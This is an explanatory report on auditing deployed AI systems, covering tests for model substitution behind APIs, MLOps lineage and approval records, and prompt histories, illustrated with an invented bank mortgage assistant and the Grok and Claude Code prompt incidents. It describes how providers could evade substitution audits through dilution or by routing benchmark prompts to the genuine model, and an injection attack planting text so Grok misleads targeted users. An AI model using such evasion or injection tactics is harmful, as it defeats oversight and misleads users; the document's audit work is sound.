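Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues found that a hidden instruction could usually make a model claim to be a different one, and that models rarely gave their own size or level of quantisation correctly. Comparing individual answers does not work either. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) every time, which should make the answers repeatable. Over 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from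 the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and serving software.

Researchers have therefore developed tests that compare whole samples of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one sample from the API and another from a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. If k is this count, the test calculates

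D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are answers from the API, and E is the average. If the same model produced both samples, answers resemble each other as much across the samples as within them, and D is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the samples and recalculate D.

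With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a provider's service for one Llama model. They flagged 11 that differed from both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag does not identify the cause, which could be a different model, quantisation, a watermark or a faulty setting. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that no provider learned of the results before publication.

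The test is less effective against a provider that tries to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues found that its power to detect 8-bit copies of smaller models stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the copy. For larger models, the test did no better than chance when quantised copies produced 20% of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this practice "dilution", as distinct from full substitution. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, so auditors should use prompts that resemble ordinary traffic.

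### Variation among honest providers

Honest providers serve the same model with different temperatures (the setting that controls how varied the answers are), repetition penalties and system prompts. A test that compares every provider with one reference set-up can mistake these differences for the substitution of another model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for such variation. The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model and uses them to calculate how unexpected each API answer is. The score for an answer is

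z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where s measures how improbable each token is under the claimed model, H is the average value of s that the model itself would produce at that point, and σ² is the variance. The auditor then finds the single temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance out around zero. This removes most of the shifts that affect all answers alike. Answers from another model tend to remain as outliers, and the auditor counts those with a score above 3. The endpoint fails if the count exceeds a threshold based on simulations of 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups.

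With 200 requests per audit, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest endpoints. When simulated providers replaced 10% of their answers, the test detected this with a probability of at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request.

Two older tests, calibrated for the same range of honest set-ups, detected none of the 10% substitutions that the researchers tried on short answers. The first, by Gao and colleagues, used two answers per prompt instead of ten, but it also detected nothing in a separate trial with ten. The second was the rank-based uniformity test. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this test compares one API answer with about 100 answers from a local copy and checks whether its rank among them is random.

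The new test often missed substitution by the previous release of the same model. When one provider's copy of that release replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected it in only a third of audits based on short answers. When the substitute came from the developer's own platform and the answers were long, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. The test also didn't flag 4-bit copies when answers were short, and it usually flagged one endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt. These weaknesses matter in the mortgage case, where a switch between two releases of the same model could explain the bad advice.

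### Models with secret weights

If the developer keeps the weights secret, the auditor's reference answers have to come from the official service. Some intermediaries reroute requests automatically, so the auditor should restrict requests to one provider and switch off rerouting when collecting these answers, as *KBF* (2026) did.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 without documenting how they obtain access. They used a fingerprinting tool that asks a set of questions and matches the answers to a database of known models. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 had the fingerprint of a model other than the one advertised, and another three matched the advertised model unusually poorly.

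Such substitutions can distort safety evidence. When the researchers attacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with one method for getting around its safeguards, answers from the official service scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from the resellers scored about 0.67. Anyone who tested the model through a reseller would have underestimated the official version's risk.

Benchmark scores may not reveal that a provider has substituted one model for another. One endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model. The two models scored within two percentage points of each other on graduate-level science questions, but GPT-4o-mini did much better on competition mathematics.

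Zhang and colleagues also measured their methods' error rates on endpoints whose true model they knew. The fingerprinting tool flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while the test by Gao and colleagues flagged about 5% and missed 19%. These figures cover only three kinds of substitution, and a change between closely related versions might be harder to detect.

An auditor can treat a failed test as evidence of a discrepancy and ask the provider to explain it. A pass shows only that the answers were consistent with the claimed model for those prompts on those dates, because the provider could switch models the next day. The audit report should give the lowest substitution rate that the test could reliably have detected.

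### Stronger evidence from providers

Some interfaces return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues found these more sensitive to changes in the weights than the output text was. To use them, the auditor needs a reference copy of the model and has to allow for small differences caused by different hardware and software. In March 2025, several large providers did not return log probabilities.

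Specialised hardware can give stronger proof. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can issue a signed statement of the code and weights it has loaded. The auditor can compare that statement with the hashes from the evaluation without handling the weights. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a small Llama model on one graphics processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, and users waited 16% longer for an answer to begin. The provider has to adopt the hardware and make the expected hashes available, and the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

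## Engineering records from training to deployment

Matching hashes can show that the live model is the one the testers evaluated, but not what data went into it or who approved its release. For that, an auditor needs records from MLOps (machine learning operations), the tools and routines that engineers use to prepare data and to train, release and monitor models. *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes MLOps as an adaptation of DevOps, the practice of automating how teams build, test and release ordinary software.

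Version control software saves each change to the code as a commit, with an identifier, an author, a date and a message. An experiment tracker records each training run, and a model registry lists the model versions those runs produced. A release pipeline tests a new version and installs it on the production servers. In one open-source project that Zampetti and colleagues examined, the code logs the parameters and results of each run in MLflow, a widely used tracker, and adds the model to MLflow's registry. During a release, a script moves the chosen version to the "Production" stage.

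### Lineage of a deployed model

An auditor can trace a live model back to its data only if each record repeats an identifier from the previous record. The table follows a model such as BankGPT through nine steps. Teams use different tools for some steps, and many record approvals only in meeting minutes or emails.

| Step | Usual source of the record | Fields that matter | Link to the next step |
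|---|---|---|---|
| Data version | Data versioning tool | Source, extraction date, hash of the contents | Data version |
| Filtering | Data pipeline | Input version, rules applied, number of items each rule removed | Filtered data version |
| Training run | Experiment tracker | Data version, code commit, base model, parameters, software environment | Run number, checkpoint hash |
| Evaluation | Test software | Hash of the tested model, version of the test set, scores, date | Evaluation number |
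| Registration | Model registry | Run number, checkpoint hash, evaluation number | Model version |
| Approval | Ticket or governance system | Approver, model version, permitted scope, conditions, reason, time | Approval number |
| Release | Release pipeline | Model version, approval number, configuration, time, person who started it | Deployment number |
| Staged rollout | Feature-flag service | Deployment number, user groups, time of each change | Deployment number |
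| Rollback | Release pipeline | Deployment withdrawn, version restored, reason, person who ordered it | New deployment number |

Suppose the customer in the mortgage case used the assistant on 14 May. With complete records, the auditor could work backwards through an invented lineage like this one:

- The feature-flag log puts the customer's user group on deployment dep-291 that day.
- The pipeline log gives dep-291 as model version 14, released under approval apr-067.
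- The registry gives run-388 as the source of version 14.
- The tracker lists code commit 9c2e1a and data version chat-v7 for run-388.
- The filtering log identifies chat-v7 as the output of job filt-212, which removed 3,140 conversations from chat-v6.

Suppose the tracker's entry for run-388 gives the data version as "latest", a label that refers to a different dataset whenever someone adds new data. The auditor can still establish which model answered the customer, which code trained it and who approved it. But nobody can say for certain which transcripts the model learned from, so the auditor cannot tell whether the bad advice repeated an old conversation, whether job filt-212 had cleaned the data, or whether the committee had approved that dataset. Some of the test questions might also have been in the training data, which would make the test scores too high.

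If the data tool kept dated versions, the auditor could infer from the run's start time which version was the latest at that point. This is weaker evidence than a recorded version number, because the job might have read a local copy. If each update overwrote the previous data, the auditor would have to look for indirect traces. Staeves and colleagues point out that the operating system may hold evidence of which programs ran and which files changed, even when other records of data preparation are gone. If the company rented its training hardware, the supplier may also have usage logs.

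*The norm, not the labels* (2026), a paper on models that predict stress in structures, reports that the research team ran some experiments in July outside version control, so the experiment reports recorded no commit. The team later worked out the code version from the runs' console output and a comparison of the source files in released packages. There was better evidence for the settings than for the code, because the code had checked the hashes of its configuration files at start-up against documents registered in advance.

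Software can make these links automatically. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model ran machine-learning experiments under fixed controls. All 1,445 trials had a complete chain of identifiers from the proposal through the code change, run and result to the final decision, even though some failed trials had no code change or result to store. An auditor should distinguish a step that produced no output from one that nobody recorded.

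### Test results reused after a change

A complete chain of records can still mislead if the evaluation at its end is out of date. Rerunning every test after every change takes a lot of computation, so pipelines often reuse earlier results. Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool, uses a file that lists each stage's command, inputs, parameters and outputs. It reruns a stage only when the stage's definition or something on that list changes. If engineers forget to list a script, they can change the script and still get the old result.

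In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) measured how often DVC could reuse an outdated result. They replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public DVC pipelines and compared the stages DVC would have rerun with changes to the code each stage imported and the configuration files it named. DVC's rule for choosing which stages to rerun would have avoided 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of commits it would have reused at least one result after the relevant code or configuration had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines.

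Evaluation results were out of date most often, at 4.9% of those DVC would have reused, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also inspected 40 of the flagged commits by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36. In 14, the change could plausibly have altered the result, including one that rewrote a system prompt for AI agents under test.

The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois had this problem in the pipeline for its model of home values. In January 2024, a one-line change to the evaluation script altered how the office calculated statistics on whether its valuations were uniform and fair. The pipeline file did not list the script, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. The replay found that DVC would have kept outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the maintainers added the scripts to the file, and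 in none of the 141 later commits. Staff could have forced a full rerun, so this does not show that the office relied on outdated statistics.

Digital signatures do not solve the problem of unlisted files. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release check that verified who had signed each test result and which inputs it covered. It stopped eight of nine simulated faults and manipulations, but missed the one in which a test depended on an unlisted file. Automatically adding imported code to each stage's list worked much better, cutting the share of commits with outdated results from 3.3% to 0.4% while raising the share of stages rerun only from 16.6% to 18.4%. An auditor can likewise compare listed files with imported ones, starting with the evaluation stages, and then rerun a sample of those stages.

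### Approvals, waivers and attestations

Experiment trackers often omit approvals because teams usually decide to release a model in a meeting or a ticket. When a script promotes a model to production, the registry may record only the script's account. The auditor then has to find out who started the script and whether that person had the authority to do so.

Ojewale and colleagues propose putting technical events and human decisions in the same audit trail. The table gives examples of their event types.

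| Source | Event types | Information recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluation | FineTuneStart, Evaluation, CheckpointSaved, ArtifactRegistered | Code commit, data version, parameters, scores, model hash |
| Deployment | DeploymentStarted, DeploymentCompleted, RolloutChanged, ServingConfigChanged | Prompt template, settings, feature flags, rollbacks |
| Operation | InferenceRequestMetadata, GuardrailTriggered, DriftDetected, IncidentOpened | Hashes or redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs |
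| Human decisions | Approval, RiskWaiver, Attestation | Decision owner, reason, scope, conditions, supporting documents |

An approval authorises an action, such as using a dataset or widening a rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches for a fact, for example that the evaluation was complete or that the company had a licence for the data.

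Every event has the same core fields:

- `event_id`, `timestamp` and `event_type` identify the event.
- `system` and `actor` give the software and the person or account involved.
- `model_id`, `dataset_id` and `deployment_id` link it to other events.
- `details` holds information specific to that type of event.
- `prev_hash`, `curr_hash` and an optional signature, `sig`, help to reveal later alterations.

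With these fields, the auditor in the mortgage case could filter the trail by deployment number and put approvals and releases on one timeline. An industry could also add its own rules to the schema. One suggested rule would require an approval covering the right scope before any DeploymentCompleted event. Software could check this rule automatically.

Ojewale and colleagues implemented part of the design as a small open-source program. Its command-line tool prompts the decision-maker for a reason and writes the answer to the same log as the training events. They have not yet studied how organisations would use it. A required field does not guarantee a useful answer, since a manager could type "approved as discussed" every time. Auditors should read a sample of the reasons and any documents cited in them.

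Official guidance has begun to recommend recording similar information. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's AI technical standard requires agencies to make their AI systems auditable from end to end. It suggests that logs record who modified a system, under what authority and why, but agencies may meet the requirement in other ways.

### Testing whether changes followed the rules

The auditor should begin with a list of everything that reached users, taken from the production servers or the release pipeline, because a sample drawn from the approval records would miss any release that nobody approved.

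For each sampled release, the auditor compares the commits since the previous approved version with the change requests. A commit without a matching request is an undocumented change. Changes to filtering rules, evaluation code and pass marks deserve particular attention because they can make a model look safer without improving it. The auditor should also look for commits that skipped review or that only their author approved. A commit's date comes from the author's computer and can be wrong, so the code server's log is better evidence of when the change arrived.

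Next, the auditor checks that an approval preceded the release and covered the same model version and configuration. Suppose the committee approved version 14 for 10% of web users at 10:15 on 4 May, but the pipeline recorded its release at 09:50. The two systems might use different time zones, or someone might have sought approval after the release. Now suppose the approval came first, but an engineer extended the release to half of all users on 9 May. An auditor who checked only the first release date would miss the extension, and the customer who used the assistant on 14 May might have been outside the approved group.

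Emergency fixes need a separate search because they often bypass the normal pipeline. Signs include skipped tests, direct changes to a server's settings, and a rollback followed within hours by a new release. Some fixes never appear in the commit history, so the auditor should also compare the live configuration with the last approved one. Many companies allow one person to authorise an emergency fix and require a full review afterwards, so finding one is not in itself a failure. The auditor checks that this person had the authority, that the review happened on time, and that any waiver had not expired. Gomez and colleagues list release gates and override controls like these among the things an internal audit function could cover at a frontier AI company.

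### How often records are incomplete

Nobody has measured how complete these records are across private companies. The available studies cover public code, public models and research papers, where gaps are common at every stage.

Records tend to be thinnest near deployment, where an investigation of a complaint usually starts. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance, reports that machine-learning code contains the most logging statements in the training phase and the fewest in deployment. Zampetti and colleagues studied 969 open-source projects that import at least one of eight MLOps tools and found that only 24 ran such a tool in their automated GitHub workflows, which teams use to test and release software. In the other projects, a release would not automatically leave a record in the tool that tracked the training. Companies with paying customers may keep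 better records, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of 44 studies, lists limited logging and documentation among the obstacles to trustworthy MLOps.

Links to training data are often missing too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) could trace only 39,942 of 152,246 Hugging Face models (26%) to their datasets, even when counting datasets declared by a model's ancestors. It matched only 10,193 of the 12,514 different dataset names it found to an actual dataset, partly because many names were incomplete. An auditor should therefore follow each identifier to its source and not just check that the field has an entry.

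Training settings are better documented for some models than for others. In the study of AI bills of materials by Erfan and colleagues, only about a quarter of the files listed hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) found hyperparameters in 65% of 198 model cards for fine-tuned language models. But only three of those cards reported results from more than one training run, and none gave the rate at which training failed.

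Repeating the same training can produce a much worse model. Choi and colleagues trained one model 59 times to detect false answers, changing only the random seed, the number that sets random choices such as the order of the examples. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required standard, and several did little better than guessing. If the bank retrains BankGPT every quarter, good scores for the first version are weak evidence that the next will perform well. The auditor should ask for the results of every run, including those the team discarded, and check that the bank tested each new version before release.

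Even detailed configuration files can omit choices needed to reproduce a system's training. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict the effects of actions. The original paper specified ten passes through the training data, but the configuration file specified one hundred. When the researchers rebuilt the system from the released files, training soon stopped improving the model. Correcting four undocumented choices, including how to scale the images and actions, reduced the error on unseen data by a factor of 36. The researchers did not run the original training script, which may have worked.

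Studies of research papers have found similar problems:

- *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) examined 640 papers and found versioning problems, such as missing model or dataset identifiers, in 32.2%. Only 13.3% had no reproducibility problems of any kind.
- *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) judged five of 69 studies fit for reproduction. None of the five could be reproduced in full.
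- Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, found that 33% of 687 papers from a leading AI conference came with code, data and model weights. The best AI agent they tried reproduced the main result of 41% of a sample of such papers, and of at most 15% when there was no code.

The last result is partly due to the agents' mistakes, since the researchers had checked that the necessary files were available. An auditor who fails to reproduce a result should likewise check the attempt for errors before concluding that the records are inadequate.

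### Records divided between supplier and deployer

The bank depends on the supplier's records for anything that happened before its own fine-tuning, and often only a model name links those records to the bank's. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether that link is reliable at nine companies that offer their own models through an API.

| Information available to outsiders | Companies, out of nine |
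|---|---|
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of the fixed versions behind general model names | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to verify that an API answer came from the system tested | 0 |

A general name can cover many models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while changing the model behind it across ten documented releases in nineteen months. A bank that logged only this name could not tell from it which model it had used, just as a data version called "latest" does not identify the data. One person scored the companies and a colleague checked the evidence. The scores cover public information, and a large customer might obtain more under its contract.

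The hosting company also matters. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September. Some hosts also add their own content filters. The bank should therefore record the host as well as the model, request a fixed version wherever possible, and log the version name returned with each answer. Ojewale and colleagues would also have the bank keep the supplier documents it relied on when choosing the model. If the auditor plans to test the supplier's model directly, the contract should allow this, because the terms of six of the nine companies prohibit or could discourage such testing.

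A supplier can connect its records to the bank's without handing them over. In the scheme Ojewale and colleagues propose, the supplier would give the bank a signed reference to an entry in its own audit trail, with a few details such as the model version and file hash. The bank would store this reference with its own approval. An auditor could then confirm that the supplier had made the entry and that it concerned the right model. The auditor would still need to see the supplier's records, or a report from someone who had seen them, to judge whether the testing was adequate.

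## Prompt histories

The bank wrote the assistant's prompt templates itself, unlike the base model, so it has to keep their history. Prompts are part of the system, and changing one can cause configuration drift. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes how the company added an instruction to keep answers short to Claude Code, its Claude-based coding tool, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The model's weights had not changed, so checking the hashes in an inventory of model files would not have revealed the new instruction.

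### What the model receives

Users write only a small part of the text that reaches a model. Coding agents are programs, such as Claude Code, that let a model read, edit and run code. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents and intercepted the first request each release sent to its main model. The request from the latest Claude Code release they tested had 74,078 characters. Descriptions of the available tools took up 77% of it and the system prompt 13%, while the researchers' own one-sentence message accounted for 0.03%. One tool description was longer than all the instructions outside the tool descriptions. An auditor who read only the system prompt would have missed that description's rule that the model should use the tool only when the user explicitly asked.

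The table shows how the parts of a request might look in the mortgage assistant.

| Component | Example | Fixed or assembled | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rules on scope, tone and referrals to staff | Mostly fixed | Every version |
| Prompt template | Wording around the customer's question, with blanks | Fixed, apart from the blanks | Every version, and the values inserted |
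| Tool descriptions | How to call the affordability calculator | Fixed, but the selection can vary | Every version, and the tools offered in each conversation |
| Retrieved passages | Current rates and eligibility rules | Assembled for each question | The passages, or their document and version numbers |
| Memory | Notes from the customer's earlier conversations | Assembled for each conversation | The notes as they stood at the time |
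| User text | The question and earlier messages | New each time | The messages themselves |

Engineers can keep the fixed text under version control, like code. The bank has to log the assembled parts as the model received them, or keep enough information to rebuild them. An auditor can rebuild a retrieved passage from its document and version numbers, but not if the product catalogue overwrites old rates. Ojewale and colleagues therefore recommend versioning the search index and the tool definitions as well as the prompts.

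Even a complete history of the prompt files may not show what the model received. Paixão and colleagues point out that a developer can switch the model to another prompt file by editing one line of code, which leaves both files unchanged. Instructions can also come from another software package, and a feature flag can determine whether the program sends them. The auditor should capture some live requests and compare them with the stored versions.

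The labels inside a request can also be wrong about who wrote the text. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, two of the agents in the study, put some of their own text in messages labelled as the user's. They also sometimes insert the reply "Got it. Thanks for the context!", which the model never wrote. An investigator who relied on such labels in the bank's logs could attribute the bank's words to the customer.

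Storing the full prompt with every answer would take a lot of space, mostly for repeated text. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of coding agents, stored each distinct version of an instruction file once and linked it to the code changes made while it was in force. In that study, 676 versions covered 10,763 changes. The bank could likewise store each template once and log its hash with every answer.

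### What a history should contain

Developers need prompt histories for their own work. The questions listed in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) include which version a particular run used, what changed between two versions and whether the change altered the prompt's behaviour. An auditor also needs to know who was responsible and which users the change affected. An adequate history therefore contains:

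- the full text of each version and its differences from the previous one
- the author, the reviewer and the reason for the change
- the tests run before release, with their results and the model version used
- the exact times at which the version went live and was withdrawn
- the share of users who received it, and how the system selected them

Exact times matter because some versions are in use only briefly. Release 2.1.69 of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding other tools, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the definitions a day later. An auditor who compared monthly copies would probably have seen no change.

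The following invented log covers the period in which the mortgage customer used the assistant. Each version number would link to the full text.

| Version | Change | Author / reviewer | Reason | Tests before release | Live (UTC) | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pt-31 | Added "Ask about income and debts before naming a product" | Osei / Brandt | Advice too general | 200 suitability cases, 196 passed | 22 April 08:00 to 15 May 16:20 | 100%, then 75% from 12 May 09:00 |
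| pt-32 | Added "Keep answers under 80 words" | Lind / Brandt | Customers abandoning long answers | 40 checks of length and tone, all passed | 12 May 09:00 to 15 May 16:20 | 25% |
| pt-33 | Removed the word limit | Lind / none recorded | Short answers left out affordability warnings | None recorded | From 15 May 16:20 | 100% |

The customer used the assistant on 14 May and so received either pt-31 or pt-32. The log doesn't show which, but a template hash stored with the conversation would. If it was pt-32, the bank had tested the new template for length and tone but not for suitable advice, and the auditor can ask Brandt why that was enough. The auditor would also check whether the rules for emergency fixes allowed Lind to release pt-33 without a reviewer or tests.

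The log does not prove that the word limit caused the bad advice. To test this, the auditor could ask the same model the customer's question several times with each template, using that day's rates and generation settings.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in its live system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee and argued that the system was working as it should, because the company had kept the prompts visible to users.

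In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat reproduces xAI's explanation that someone had bypassed the company's review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing prompts without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

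xAI's records were good enough to date the change and to show that a control had failed in operation. Outsiders could not confirm either point. As VentureBeat notes, xAI did not disclose who made the change, exactly what it said or how it got past review. Even the time is ambiguous, because California was on daylight time in May and 3:15 PST would have been 4:15 there. An hour's error could put many replies under the wrong prompt, so logs should use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

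Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced this to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which brought back instructions the company no longer used. The update was live for 16 hours. Someone who checked only for edits to the current prompt file might have found none from that night.

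To find out which instructions were responsible, xAI ran experiments that included ablations, in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what effect each has. The company identified three lines, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The independent AI researcher Simon Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. Before xAI gave its explanation, Willison had tried to work out the cause from the published prompts, and the gap led him to pick different lines.

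Willison also reports that the programmer Ian Bicking doubted a prompt change could fully explain the episode, because other companies' models do not turn racist after a small edit. The ablations support xAI's claim that the three lines triggered the behaviour, but they do not rule out a weakness in the model. An auditor could test for such a weakness by giving the same prompt to other models.

### Three changes to Claude Code

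In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. It eventually found three causes.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the program less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
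| Instruction to limit the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Poorer coding |

The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like one broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic could use the dates to separate them. For example, the length limit could not have caused any complaint made before 16 April. But the other two changes were both in effect from 26 March to 7 April, so the dates alone were not enough to tell which had caused a particular complaint.

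The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. It had passed several weeks of internal tests. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction immediately. A prompt history should name the tests, because a log entry reading "tests passed" would have been accurate before the release.

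Users' own records also helped. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported. Auditors can use session files to detect a change in behaviour and the change history to look for possible reasons.

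Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's account. Because Claude Code runs on users' computers, Paixão and colleagues were able to capture the first request from 493 of its 494 eligible releases. Outsiders could use the same method to find which releases contained the length limit. The method would not work for BankGPT, because the bank's own servers would assemble the prompt.

Anthropic has since begun running a broad set of evaluations on each affected model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make such changes easier to review and audit. It also plans longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. An auditor can check later prompt changes against these specific commitments.

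### How developers document prompt changes

Open-source projects rarely record prompt changes in the detail that the Grok and Claude Code investigations required. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 Python projects. Of the 931 commit messages, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change. Of those, 62 gave specifics and 142 were as vague as "Update prompts".

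Developers added material much more often than they removed it, and 15 of the changes introduced a contradiction. One developer changed the amount of code to produce at a time from 400 lines to 150, but left a request for "the next 400 lines" at the end of the prompt. An auditor who read only the edited line would have missed the conflict, so a prompt history needs to include the full text as well as the differences.

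The researchers tried to compare answers before and after documented changes in 101 projects, but only seven had suitable test cases or example inputs. Missing run-time values, such as database contents, often made it hard to reconstruct the full prompt. In those seven, four changes worked as intended, two had no visible effect and one had an unintended effect. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often prompt changes fail, but the results show why an auditor should not treat the stated purpose of a change as evidence of its effect.

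Paixão and colleagues found better documentation in four open-source coding agents. They grouped the commits behind each change to the agents' instructions or tools into 496 units, most of them pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review). A language model classified the stated reasons, and its classifications closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample. In 48% of the units, developers explained why they had changed the text sent to the model. In another 42%, they explained only the accompanying code change, and in the rest they gave no reason.

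Paixão and colleagues searched review discussions and linked issues as well as commit messages, while the earlier study looked only at commit messages, so comparing the two studies does not show that documentation has improved. Their results do suggest that review produces better records. Developers gave no reason in 38% of the units without a pull request, compared with 7% of those with one.

The stated reason for a change can also omit its relevance to safety. Of 24 units that altered rules on permissions and risky operations and gave a reason, only two mentioned safety. An auditor looking for safety-related changes should therefore search the prompt text as well as the explanations.

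A short history does not necessarily mean that records are missing. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 155 instruction files for coding agents and found that half had never changed since they were created. Copies are a bigger problem because they make it harder to trace versions of the same prompt. Li, Masri and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* that 10.1% of 24,800 shared prompts were exact duplicates. Of the 67 repositories that were general prompt collections, only five named any authors. Like the studies of MLOps records, all of these studies cover public projects.

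### Published prompts as evidence

Some companies publish their system prompts. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, records that Anthropic began doing so in August 2024, with prompts dated 12 July. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, used these published prompts to compare the two versions line by line. The 4.7 prompt had a much longer section on child safety and new rules for responding to users who show signs of disordered eating. An auditor could use such a comparison to decide which safety tests to repeat.

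The archive covers only part of what the model receives. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, as it stood in late November 2026, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats. Updates to the prompt do not apply to the API, so a bank that used Claude through the API could not rely on the archive as a record of its own assistant's instructions. Willison notes that the archive leaves out the tool descriptions, which Paixão and colleagues found to be the largest part of Claude Code's requests.

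Asking the model to fill the gaps gives weak evidence, because a model's account of its instructions can be wrong. Willison obtained two plausible answers this way: a list of tools and, in September 2026, an answer from Claude that further blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on. When a user appeared to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, Willison cautioned that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search.

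A published prompt is only a document until the company can link it to the prompt used in production, which makes it a record. xAI was updating its public prompts by hand at the time of the July incident, and Willison recommended publishing each new version automatically when it goes live. An auditor with inside access can test the link by comparing hashes of the published text and the production text.

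### The case for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish prompts, since a rival could copy in seconds a prompt that took months to refine. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details should remain confidential, and that the public often needs experts to interpret them. They propose giving auditors secure access and letting them publish their conclusions. Under this arrangement, the need for confidentiality may justify withholding prompts from the public, but it does not justify withholding them from the auditor.

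Knowing a prompt can also help attackers. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. An attacker who knew this could plant text that made Grok give false answers only to a particular person or to users in one country. If the bank published its rules for spotting suspicious questions, fraudsters could word their questions to avoid detection.

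Keeping a prompt secret gives only limited protection, however. Paixão and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers recovered hidden prompts, including those of coding agents. An auditor should not count secrecy as a strong control. The auditor should also ask whether the bank has tested the assistant against an attacker who already knows the prompt.

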